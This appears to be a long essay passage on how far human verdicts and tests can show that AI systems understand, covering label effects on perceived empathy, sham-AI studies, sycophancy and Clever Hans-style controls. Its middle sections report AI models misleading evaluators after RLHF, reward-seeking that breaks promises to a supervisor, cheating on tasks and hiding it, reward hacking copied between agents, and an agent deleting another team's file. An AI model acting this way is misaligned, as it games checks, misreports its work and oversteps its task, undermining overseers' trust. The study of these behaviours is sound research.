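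The persona result also limits what a win can show. The same network won 36% of its games with one set of instructions and 73% with another. Its knowledge of the world was practically the same, so most of the difference must come from how it presented itself. Bergen suggested that the models can appear human but may not be able to work out how. A high win rate is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can play a social role described to it, but very poor evidence that it understands medicine or law, because hardly anyone asked about those subjects.

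### Separating the label from the text

In a Turing test, the witness's words and the interrogator's beliefs about the witness change together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the interrogator's judgement. A *label experiment* separates them. Researchers collect texts by people and by an AI, then choose at random whether to tell each reader that a person or an AI wrote the text, so that each kind of text appears under both labels.

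The made-up ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how this works.

| | Readers believe a person wrote it | Readers believe an AI wrote it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| An AI wrote it | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.4 | |

The row averages show that readers rate the AI's texts 0.8 points higher than the people's, averaged over both labels. The column averages show the expectation effect, which is that readers rate the same texts 0.6 points lower when the label leads them to believe an AI wrote them.

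Without this design, a researcher might wrongly conclude that people and the AI write about equally well. If every reader knew the true author, the scores would be 4.6 for people and 4.8 for the AI. The AI's text has an advantage of 0.8, but the AI label lowers its score by 0.6, leaving a gap of only 0.2.

In this table the AI label lowers scores by 0.6 points in both rows, but its effect could differ between rows. If the AI's texts had scored 5.1 under the AI label, the label would have lowered their score by only 0.3, and its effect would depend on the text. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and researchers need texts from both sources to detect one. Many label experiments use texts from only one source, so they can measure the effect of the label but not the effect of the text.

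In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues on whether people "feel heard", participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Each reply was labelled, correctly or incorrectly, as coming from a human or an AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants generally felt more heard when the AI wrote the reply, and also when the reply was labelled as human. When the labels were accurate, participants felt equally heard by people and by the AI.

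### How much an AI label lowers ratings

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question, nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some of them that another participant was writing it and others that an AI was. An AI wrote every reply, but people who believed that a person had written to them found the reply more empathic (d = 0.34).

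The measure d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. With a d of 0.34, a randomly chosen person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a different language model and 272 people and found a slightly larger effect (d = 0.47).

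People also judge medical advice differently depending on who they think wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that people rated advice as more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) when they thought it came from a human rather than an AI. Advice credited to a human working with an AI was rated no better than advice credited to an AI alone. The labels did not affect how comprehensible people found the advice, perhaps because readers can check that for themselves.

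Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used the full design, with 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4. In their first experiment, 641 people rated the advice on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings of overall quality were:

| | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
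| Human advice | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| AI advice | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The AI's advice scored higher than human advice under every label, and also when both were labelled correctly (3.91 against 3.64). The label had no statistically significant effect.

In the other study, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two very short stories by Claude, a language model. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stories scored an average of 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with the AI's name and 4.37 with no author named. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the label strongly affected how long readers thought the story had taken to write. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the story carried the human's name and six minutes when it carried the AI's.

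Festor and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the earlier findings, but the results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. In the table below, the figures for their first experiment and for the stories are rough calculations from the published averages. A positive number means the same kind of text scored higher under the human label.

| Study | What people rated | Effect of the human label (d) |
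|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.47 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.34 |
| Reis and colleagues | Reliability of medical advice | 0.28 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Quality of relationship advice | 0.26 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Quality of relationship advice | 0.15 |
| Todasco and Cesare | Overall quality of a short story | 0.14 |

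Every effect is in the same direction, and the story experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Its result is compatible with an effect anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.45, a range that includes the original empathy result. The evidence is therefore less contradictory than it seems if you know only that one study found an effect and another found none.

The text usually has a larger effect than the label. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a pooled estimate, from 19 comparisons, that AI-written text scores 0.54 higher than human-written text on perceived empathy, on a similar scale. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), describes the two effects as duelling. An advantage of 0.54 for the text would usually outweigh a penalty of about 0.3 for the label, as happened with the relationship advice.

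### Why the label matters more in some studies

Part of the remaining variation probably comes from whether people noticed the label. In the first experiment on relationship advice, the researchers excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. The remaining participants may not have paid much attention to the label either. For the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. The label's effects on how people judged the advice's quality, and on whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations like those of the person seeking advice, then became statistically significant.

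Excluding people can also bias the comparison between groups. After the exclusions in the first experiment, 268 people remained in the group with the AI label but only 218 in the group with the human label. If the people who forgot or doubted the human label differed from the rest, the two groups were no longer fully comparable.

The label also seems to matter more for some qualities than for others. Psychologists distinguish recognising what someone feels (cognitive empathy) from sharing the feeling (affective empathy) and caring about their welfare (motivational empathy). Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that when Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies stressing recognition, people rated them almost the same under both labels, but the human label raised ratings of replies stressing sharing or caring. Zhao likewise found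 a clear effect for sharing and caring but not for recognition. Recognising a feeling is the part of empathy closest to understanding, so people may be fairly willing to credit an AI with understanding them even when they doubt that it cares.

Whether the text is addressed to the person judging it may also matter. The effects were largest among people who had just described an experience of their own, whereas the readers of relationship advice and short stories were judging texts meant for others. Perry (2026), in *Empathy as a predictive signal*, suggests that we value empathy partly because it helps us predict how close and committed another person will be. Empathy that takes no time or effort is a weaker signal. This fits the pattern, although empathy from an anonymous stranger on a research website isn't a strong sign of future commitment either.

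Another popular explanation is effort. The simplest form of this explanation is that people value a text according to the work behind it. The story experiment counts against this, because cutting the supposed writing time from 148 minutes to six did not lower the ratings much. Readers who imagined more work did enjoy the stories more, but they may have imagined more work because they enjoyed them.

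Opposing effects can also cancel out in an average. Todasco and Cesare found that people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story with a human's name on it than one with an AI's name, while people with a high opinion of AI showed no such preference. The result of a label experiment therefore depends partly on who took part.

### When a label raises expectations

Labelling a system as AI does not always make people think less of it. Many people expect AI to be good at technical tasks, and companies often label products as AI when they contain little or none. In medicine, a *placebo* is a dummy treatment that may make patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers have similarly given people a sham AI to study the effects of belief in AI alone.

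von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Each student did so three times. Once the mouse was simply a mouse. Another time, the researchers said that an AI was correcting jerky movements and speeding up long ones. In the remaining condition, they said that an AI was adjusting the mouse to the student's heart rate and perspiration, and strapped a fake sensor to the student's hand. The mouse worked in exactly the same way throughout.

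The task relies on *Fitts's law*, a well-tested rule that people take longer to hit a target when it is further away or smaller. In its basic form, the difficulty of a movement, in bits, is log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a *throughput* of 5 bits per second, a measure that increases with both speed and accuracy.

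| | Ordinary mouse | Sham movement AI | Sham body-sensing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Perceived usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The students expected to do much better with either sham AI but did no better. Their ratings of workload and usability didn't reliably improve either. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but the differences in throughput were tiny.

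In interviews, the students described the mouse with the sham movement AI as "smoother" and "faster", and one was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements. A company could have used these comments as strong testimonials. None of the students suspected deception when the researchers asked about it.

Other sham-AI studies have had mixed results. Von Felten and colleagues cite one in which people still rated their own performance more highly after the task, although it had not improved, and another in which people became faster. Clicking on targets is a practised skill that extra effort or confidence can do little to improve. Expectations may matter more in tasks where motivation affects the result. If an AI label can make users perform better, then even a measured improvement in people who use an AI may come partly from their belief in it. The same concern arises in trials of therapy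 chatbots, where a patient's hope of getting better can itself help.

### What a label effect implies about the system

A label effect, in which people rate the same text differently depending on who they are told wrote it, is a fact about the judges. The author's understanding is the same under either label. If ratings fall when people learn that an AI wrote a reply, this doesn't show that the AI understood less than they had thought. Likewise, a persona or a marketing claim can raise people's opinion of a system without adding to its understanding.

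When people prefer the AI's relationship advice however it is labelled, favourable expectations don't explain the preference. The lack of a label effect still doesn't show that the AI understands, because people could be responding to style or any other difference between the texts. One such difference may be the use of a template, as the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* suggests. A model can follow a popular template for comforting people without understanding much about the person it is comforting.

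Knowing where a text came from can be relevant evidence, so a label effect isn't always a bias. Maudlin made this point about the fruit in a shop that may also stock convincing imitations. Festor and colleagues asked readers whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to those of the person seeking advice. Someone who doubts that machines have emotions has a good reason to answer differently when the author is a machine. A patient who can't check medical advice may also sensibly consider how reliable its source has been. The label is a distraction only when the question is about the text alone, such as whether it is clear or its argument is valid.

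People may also care who wrote a reply for reasons unrelated to its quality. A person can want a friend's sympathy, for example, without believing that the friend will express it better. In four studies, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*) let participants choose between correctly labelled replies from a human and an AI. Participants chose the human more often, but gave the AI's replies higher ratings when they chose those. These ratings may be slightly biased in the AI's favour, because people who like AI presumably chose it more often.

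The main problem with using people's verdicts as evidence is that strong expectations make the verdicts less sensitive to the system. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that judges read a system's answers and say whether it understands the subject. Judges with no particular expectations say yes 80% of the time if it does understand and 40% of the time if it doesn't, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 2. Judges who expect to be impressed might say yes 95% and 85% of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 1.1. Judges who expect a fraud might say yes only 40% and 10% of the time. A yes from them has a ratio of 4, but a no is weak evidence because they usually say no even when the system does understand. ELIZA's users were like the judges who expect to be impressed, since they took almost any reply as a sign of a thoughtful listener.

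The usual precaution is to hide the source, as rating arenas do until the user has voted. This prevents a label from influencing the judges, but they still have expectations. A typical reader of an unlabelled story guessed that the author had spent about 75 minutes on it. That is half the guess for a story labelled as human but about 12 times the guess for one labelled as AI, so many of these readers probably assumed that a person was the author. Rubin and colleagues also found that people who suspected, without being told, that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic. Researchers can at least ask judges at the end who they think wrote each text and check whether the ratings follow the guesses. Those guesses will change as people read more AI writing, so blind ratings from different years may not be comparable even if the texts are identical.

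## Systems trained or inclined to please their judges

ELIZA's users misjudged a program that had not been shaped by their reactions. Judges' mistakes matter more when developers train a system on people's verdicts, because the training favours whatever answers people approve, including those they approve by mistake.

### How selection weakens a sign

Suppose a judge approves 80% of a system's answers on subjects the system understands and 40% on subjects it doesn't. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of understanding. Now suppose the system drafts n answers to each question, and a program that can predict the judge's verdicts picks one the judge will approve, if there is one. If each draft has an independent chance of approval, the judge approves the final answer with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ when the system understands and 1 − 0.6ⁿ when it doesn't. The last column assumes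 a prior probability of 0.20 that the system understands.

| Drafts per question | Approval with understanding | Approval without understanding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 5 | Over 99% | 92% | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | Over 99% | 99% | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The judge applies the same standards in every row. With ten drafts the system wins approval almost every time, so its approvals are almost no evidence that it understands.

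Training on human feedback has a similar effect, because it makes convincing answers more common whether or not they are right. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. The more easily a wrong answer can score well, the more reliability the measure loses. If a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, for example, its approval is equally good evidence of correctness whether the system submitted one draft or a thousand.

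### The gaming problem

A system can also learn the signs of a quality from its training text, without any judge rewarding them. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the *gaming problem* and raise it about sentience, the capacity to feel. Scientists look for sentience in animals through behaviour, such as tending a wound. A crab that nurses an injured claw didn't learn to do so from written descriptions, but a language model has been trained on many human descriptions of pain, so it can reproduce the behaviour whether or not it feels anything.

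The problem applies only partly to understanding. Describing pain is separate from feeling it, so a system could copy the description perfectly and feel nothing. Understanding is harder to separate from its signs. A model can copy a textbook's explanation of why planets move in ellipses, but to answer any new question about orbits as an expert would, it needs some way of working out the answers. An ability theorist would say that a system that has one understands orbits. On a model-based account, whether it understands would still depend on how it works out the answers.

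The gaming problem is therefore serious for fluent explanations and answers to familiar questions, but much less so for correct answers that nobody had written down before, such as the proofs of autumn 2026.

### Errors that become more convincing

Training can make a system's errors harder to notice even if nothing in the system aims to mislead. Similarly, moths came to match tree bark without any plan to fool birds, because birds ate the ones that stood out.

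Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For the passages, 35 evaluators saw the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

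The researchers compared each model's answers before and after training. They trained one version of the passage model to score well with a program that imitated Chatbot Arena's voters, and another to score well with a program that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few such tests.

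Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. The table shows how the evaluators' accuracy changed.

| Task and basis of the reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved | Highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
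| Passages, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

The last column roughly estimates how strongly an approval could indicate that an answer was right. It assumes that evaluators approved every right answer, so the real ratios were probably lower. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than random guessing after the training.

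After training, the passage model still invented evidence, but its inventions were more persuasive and its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. One program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the earlier model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set.

The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they weren't just making less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests the cause was the gap between what the reward measured and what was correct, rather than the training method itself.

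The percentages don't apply to the systems of late 2026, which are far more capable, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But the same thing can happen wherever judges can't tell right answers from wrong ones and their verdicts shape the system. High ratings for a system trained this way are weaker evidence than the same ratings for one that wasn't trained to earn them.

### Agreement with the user

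*Sycophancy* is a system's tendency to flatter its users and support what they already think. It can make people feel understood, but when a user has just said which way they are leaning, the system needs no other information to agree.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured how sycophantic a typical chatbot is and how it affects people's choices. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest some money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision without a chat, after a chat of about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a similar chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

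The researchers listed the considerations for and against each choice and checked which ones the chatbot raised. On a rough calculation from their estimates, the ordinary chatbot raised about 40% of the considerations that favoured the participant's leaning and 26% of those that opposed it. The more sycophantic version raised about 45% and 15%, respectively.

Participants' own messages could explain some of this imbalance, so Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the chatbot standard opening messages that described the same decision but leaned opposite ways. In its first reply, the ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if the message leaned toward the side that consideration supported. Its choice of arguments depended partly on the user's opinion, which has no bearing on how good the arguments are.

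The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect in either direction, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push such people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

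These results are hard to explain if the chatbot only echoed its users. It gave them facts and counterarguments. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to flattery discount it.

A biased adviser can still be informative if we know the bias. Suppose a chatbot endorses 90% of sound plans and 70% of unsound ones. Its endorsement is evidence that a plan is sound, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, but its objection is evidence that the plan is unsound, with a ratio of 3. Similarly, we can learn more about whether a sycophantic system understands a subject from its objections, and from whether they are good, than from its agreement.

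Sycophancy isn't proof that a system lacks understanding. A system may be able to state the best objection to a plan but leave it out because the user seems keen, in which case its performance would understate its competence.

Developers don't seem to face pressure to make their models ever more flattering. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found that all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but this tendency had not clearly grown since 2024. However, participants had only short chats about set tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how months of agreement about a user's personal life might affect them.

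### Behaviour directed at the evaluator

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automated grader can score, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so developers can't tell from good behaviour which kind they have.

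Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The experiment on honesty worked as follows:

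1. The researchers made two copies of an early version and two of a late one.
2. They trained one copy of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.
3. They gave every copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task.
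4. They compared how often the two copies of each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The leadership's wishes were always the opposite of the grader's, so a model that followed the leadership would have produced a negative difference. The late version mostly followed the grader. Anyone who had tested it only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have concluded that it was committed to honesty.

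Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, to check whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better. The late versions sided with the grader more strongly than the early ones did, but conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the leadership, changed comparatively little. Better absorption should have affected both. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though it did less well with the model trained to please users.

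Reward-seeking grew less on some programming tests than on others. The percentages come from intermediate versions without safety training, so they don't describe the models that people use. Models also often recognise tests, and some that Højmark and colleagues examined took the conflict between grader and user to be a trap and chose accordingly.

Cheating on a task affects the evidence more directly, because a system that cheats can pass without doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In December 2026, it listed cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok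 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Suppose two models each pass 80 of 100 tasks, but one cheats in one run and the other in 63. Someone who saw only their scores would think them equally able, yet the first must have passed at least 79 tasks without cheating, while the second may have passed as few as 17 that way.

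The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in its tests, although it didn't prompt any model to cheat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor for cheating may have missed some cases. According to a Chinese-language account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), cheating rates on cybersecurity tests ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% across five models, and the models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked. People at AISI therefore review how a model reached its result before the institute publishes a score.

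Cheating also spreads between AI agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that the only condition for acceptance was passing the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, the rate was 94%. A hundred passes from such a team may therefore all come from one copied trick, and would then count as a single piece of evidence.

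### What deception shows

A student who bluffs through an oral medical exam may know little medicine but probably knows a lot about examiners. If a machine passed the same way, its success would be poor evidence that it understood medicine, though better evidence that it understood its judges.

Suppose that a system has a 0.5 probability of understanding medicine and, independently, a 0.5 probability of understanding the examiner. If it understands either or both, it passes with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. A pass raises the probability that it understands medicine from 0.50 to 0.64. If we then discover that it understands the examiner, this falls back to 0.50, because the bluff explains the pass just as well. If we discover that it doesn't understand the examiner, the probability rises to 0.90. (The figures are invented.)

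The two kinds of understanding aren't always independent, because misleading a better judge requires more knowledge of the subject. To mislead an experienced doctor about a diagnosis, a system would need to know which mistakes the doctor would notice, and that requires knowing some medicine. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only a few minutes and relied on simple checks, so misleading them took much less knowledge.

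A system can also mislead a judge without understanding the judge. Wen and colleagues' models may have been like the moth, with training alone fitting their answers to the evaluators. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its information about the grader changed, which is better evidence, though not conclusive, that it understood how its score depended on what it did. The same result weakens the case that it kept promises because it valued honesty.

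Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that deception, strictly speaking, requires misleading someone while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the facts. A system that lies about a diagnosis must therefore represent the right one, which a merely mistaken system need not do. Proof that a wrong answer was a lie would be evidence that the system knew more than its answer suggested, though it would also be a good reason not to trust the system. Wen and colleagues do not prove that their models lied, since the models may not have known which answers were wrong.

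### Reading intentions into anecdotes

People can easily mistake an error for a lie. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on "scheming" by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In one famous story, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". Her admirers took this as an original phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

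Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in stories about AI. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested the website where the worker was hired and did the browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves. Other experiments gave models conflicting instructions about a sinister-sounding choice, such as whether to shut themselves down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a choice between two desserts. If a model wavered just as much over dessert, its wavering over shutdown would not be evidence of a will to survive.

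The gaming problem applies to these stories too. Human writing is full of plots and betrayals, which a model can copy and adapt. Summerfield and colleagues count this ability among the reasons to take scheming seriously, since a copied plot can do real harm. But because the model may be copying, a sinister remark is weak evidence that it has a settled intention, just as an actor's lines are weak evidence of what the actor wants.

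They leave open the possibility that AI systems can scheme, but ask researchers to count how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions and avoid words such as "pretending" unless the evidence supports them. Højmark and colleagues meet much of this standard. They write about a model's beliefs, but they make the word testable by changing the documents and measuring how behaviour changes. They also print passages, which they acknowledge having picked out, where the late version of o3's reasoning describes its own plan as deception. The difference between 87% and 9% is much better evidence than these passages, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

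## Testing whether success carries over to new questions and uses

In 1904, many people in Berlin believed that a horse called Hans could add, read, spell and name the day of the week for a given date. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to count with a kind of abacus. A trick seemed unlikely because Hans also answered questions from other people. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst explains how he found out what the horse was doing.

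Pfungst, a psychologist, asked each kind of question both when the questioner knew the right answer and when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
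| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The questioner was evidently helping, so Pfungst looked for how the help reached the horse. He fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort couldn't explain the failures.

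Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found that von Osten bent slightly forward after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten jerked his head up slightly, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without meaning to. Pfungst could make Hans fail by suppressing these movements, and could get any answer he liked by making them on purpose.

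The method was to name a rival explanation and find a case where it and understanding predict different results. Suppose that a horse that could add would get 90% of sums right whether or not the questioner knew the answer, while a horse that relied on the questioner would get 90% right when the questioner knew the answer and 10% otherwise. Any result obtained when the questioner knew the answer is then equally likely under both explanations (a likelihood ratio of 1), so thousands more such results would not change the odds. When the questioner didn't know the answer, each success multiplies the odds that Hans could add by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. Three successes and 28 failures therefore divide the odds by 9²⁵, or about 7 × 10²³.

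A control works only if it removes the help. Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had looked around them. He was right in 72% of those tests, so anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have concluded that he didn't need to see. In the calendar tests, Hans got four of 14 dates right, but his keeper was present and knew the answers to those four.

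### Questions the system has seen before

A language model's training data can include the questions in a test, often with their answers, which researchers call *contamination*. The model may then reproduce an answer without working it out, like a small version of Block's lookup table.

If a model has memorised a share m of the questions, and answers each of the others correctly with probability a, its expected score is m + (1 − m)a. A model that scores 90% could have memorised nothing and be able to answer 90% of new questions, or it could have memorised 80% of the test and be able to answer only half of the rest. Telling these cases apart requires knowing m, which outsiders seldom do, because they can't search the training data of most leading models.

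One remedy is to write new questions, as researchers have done with the *false-belief test*, which psychologists devised for young children. A child sees someone put an object in one place and leave. Another person then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. A child who can keep track of other people's beliefs will choose the original place.

Keller and Eisenmann describe three studies of GPT-4's social reasoning. In 2024, one group reported that GPT-4 matched people on published false-belief tests. Critics replied that it had probably seen those tests in training. Another group then wrote new tests of social reasoning, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on each task. In the third study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

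Memorised wording can't explain success on new stories. But the new stories have the same plot as the old ones, in which someone leaves, an object is moved, and the person returns and looks in the wrong place. A model could learn this plot and answer correctly without tracking what each character saw.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a pattern that usually leads to the right answer on a test but has little to do with why the answer is right. New questions that contain the same pattern don't expose the shortcut. To expose it, researchers have to change the questions so that the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

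Arithmetic in base 9 is a simple example. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the columns count ones, nines and eighty-ones instead of ones, tens and hundreds, so 27 + 62 is 100. Someone who understands why we carry digits can adapt to the new base, but relying on familiar sums gives 89. Van Duijn and colleagues report that language models performed dramatically worse on tasks changed in this way.

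They also describe a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The code was equally simple in both cases, so a system that just applied the rule would have done as well on one as on the other. GPT-4 was evidently guessing part of the message from what people usually write. Later models that reason in writing before they answer do much better, though unlikely messages are still harder for them.

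*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) applies the same idea to sentences with clauses nested inside one another. In "the mouse that the cat chased escaped", a reader can guess who chased whom without working out the grammar. The same guess would be wrong for a sentence in which the mouse chased the cat. On easy questions about sentences with two levels of complexity, Claude scored 88% for plausible sentences and 82% for implausible ones. At the sixth level, turning on its reasoning mode raised its score on easy questions by 14 points for plausible sentences and 49 for implausible ones, so it seems to have relied less on guessing. But Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

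More recent models can also default to the usual approach when it is wrong for the task. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested AI agents on programming tasks in scientific imaging. In 47 of 50 attempts at one task involving magnetic resonance imaging, Claude 4.6 Opus failed because it used the most common convention where the task required a different one. The researchers conclude from the three successes that the model had the necessary knowledge but did not reliably use it. That is plausible, but the model might also have picked the required convention by chance in those three attempts.

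### False beliefs and transparent bags

Ullman (2023), whose experiments Keller and Eisenmann describe, altered false-belief tests in this way. In one standard version, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and so believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. In many such examples, GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed the altered one.

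GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the test design is still useful. It changes the right answer while keeping nearly all the words the same, so a model that relies on the usual plot will answer incorrectly.

According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues (2025) later found that many errors on Ullman's tests came from poor knowledge of the physical world, not from an inability to represent beliefs. Models avoided many of the errors when Pi and colleagues spelled out what a transparent bag implies. This is a fair defence of the claim that a model understands beliefs, but not of the claim that it understands everyday situations, since someone who does would not need to be told that people can see through a transparent bag.

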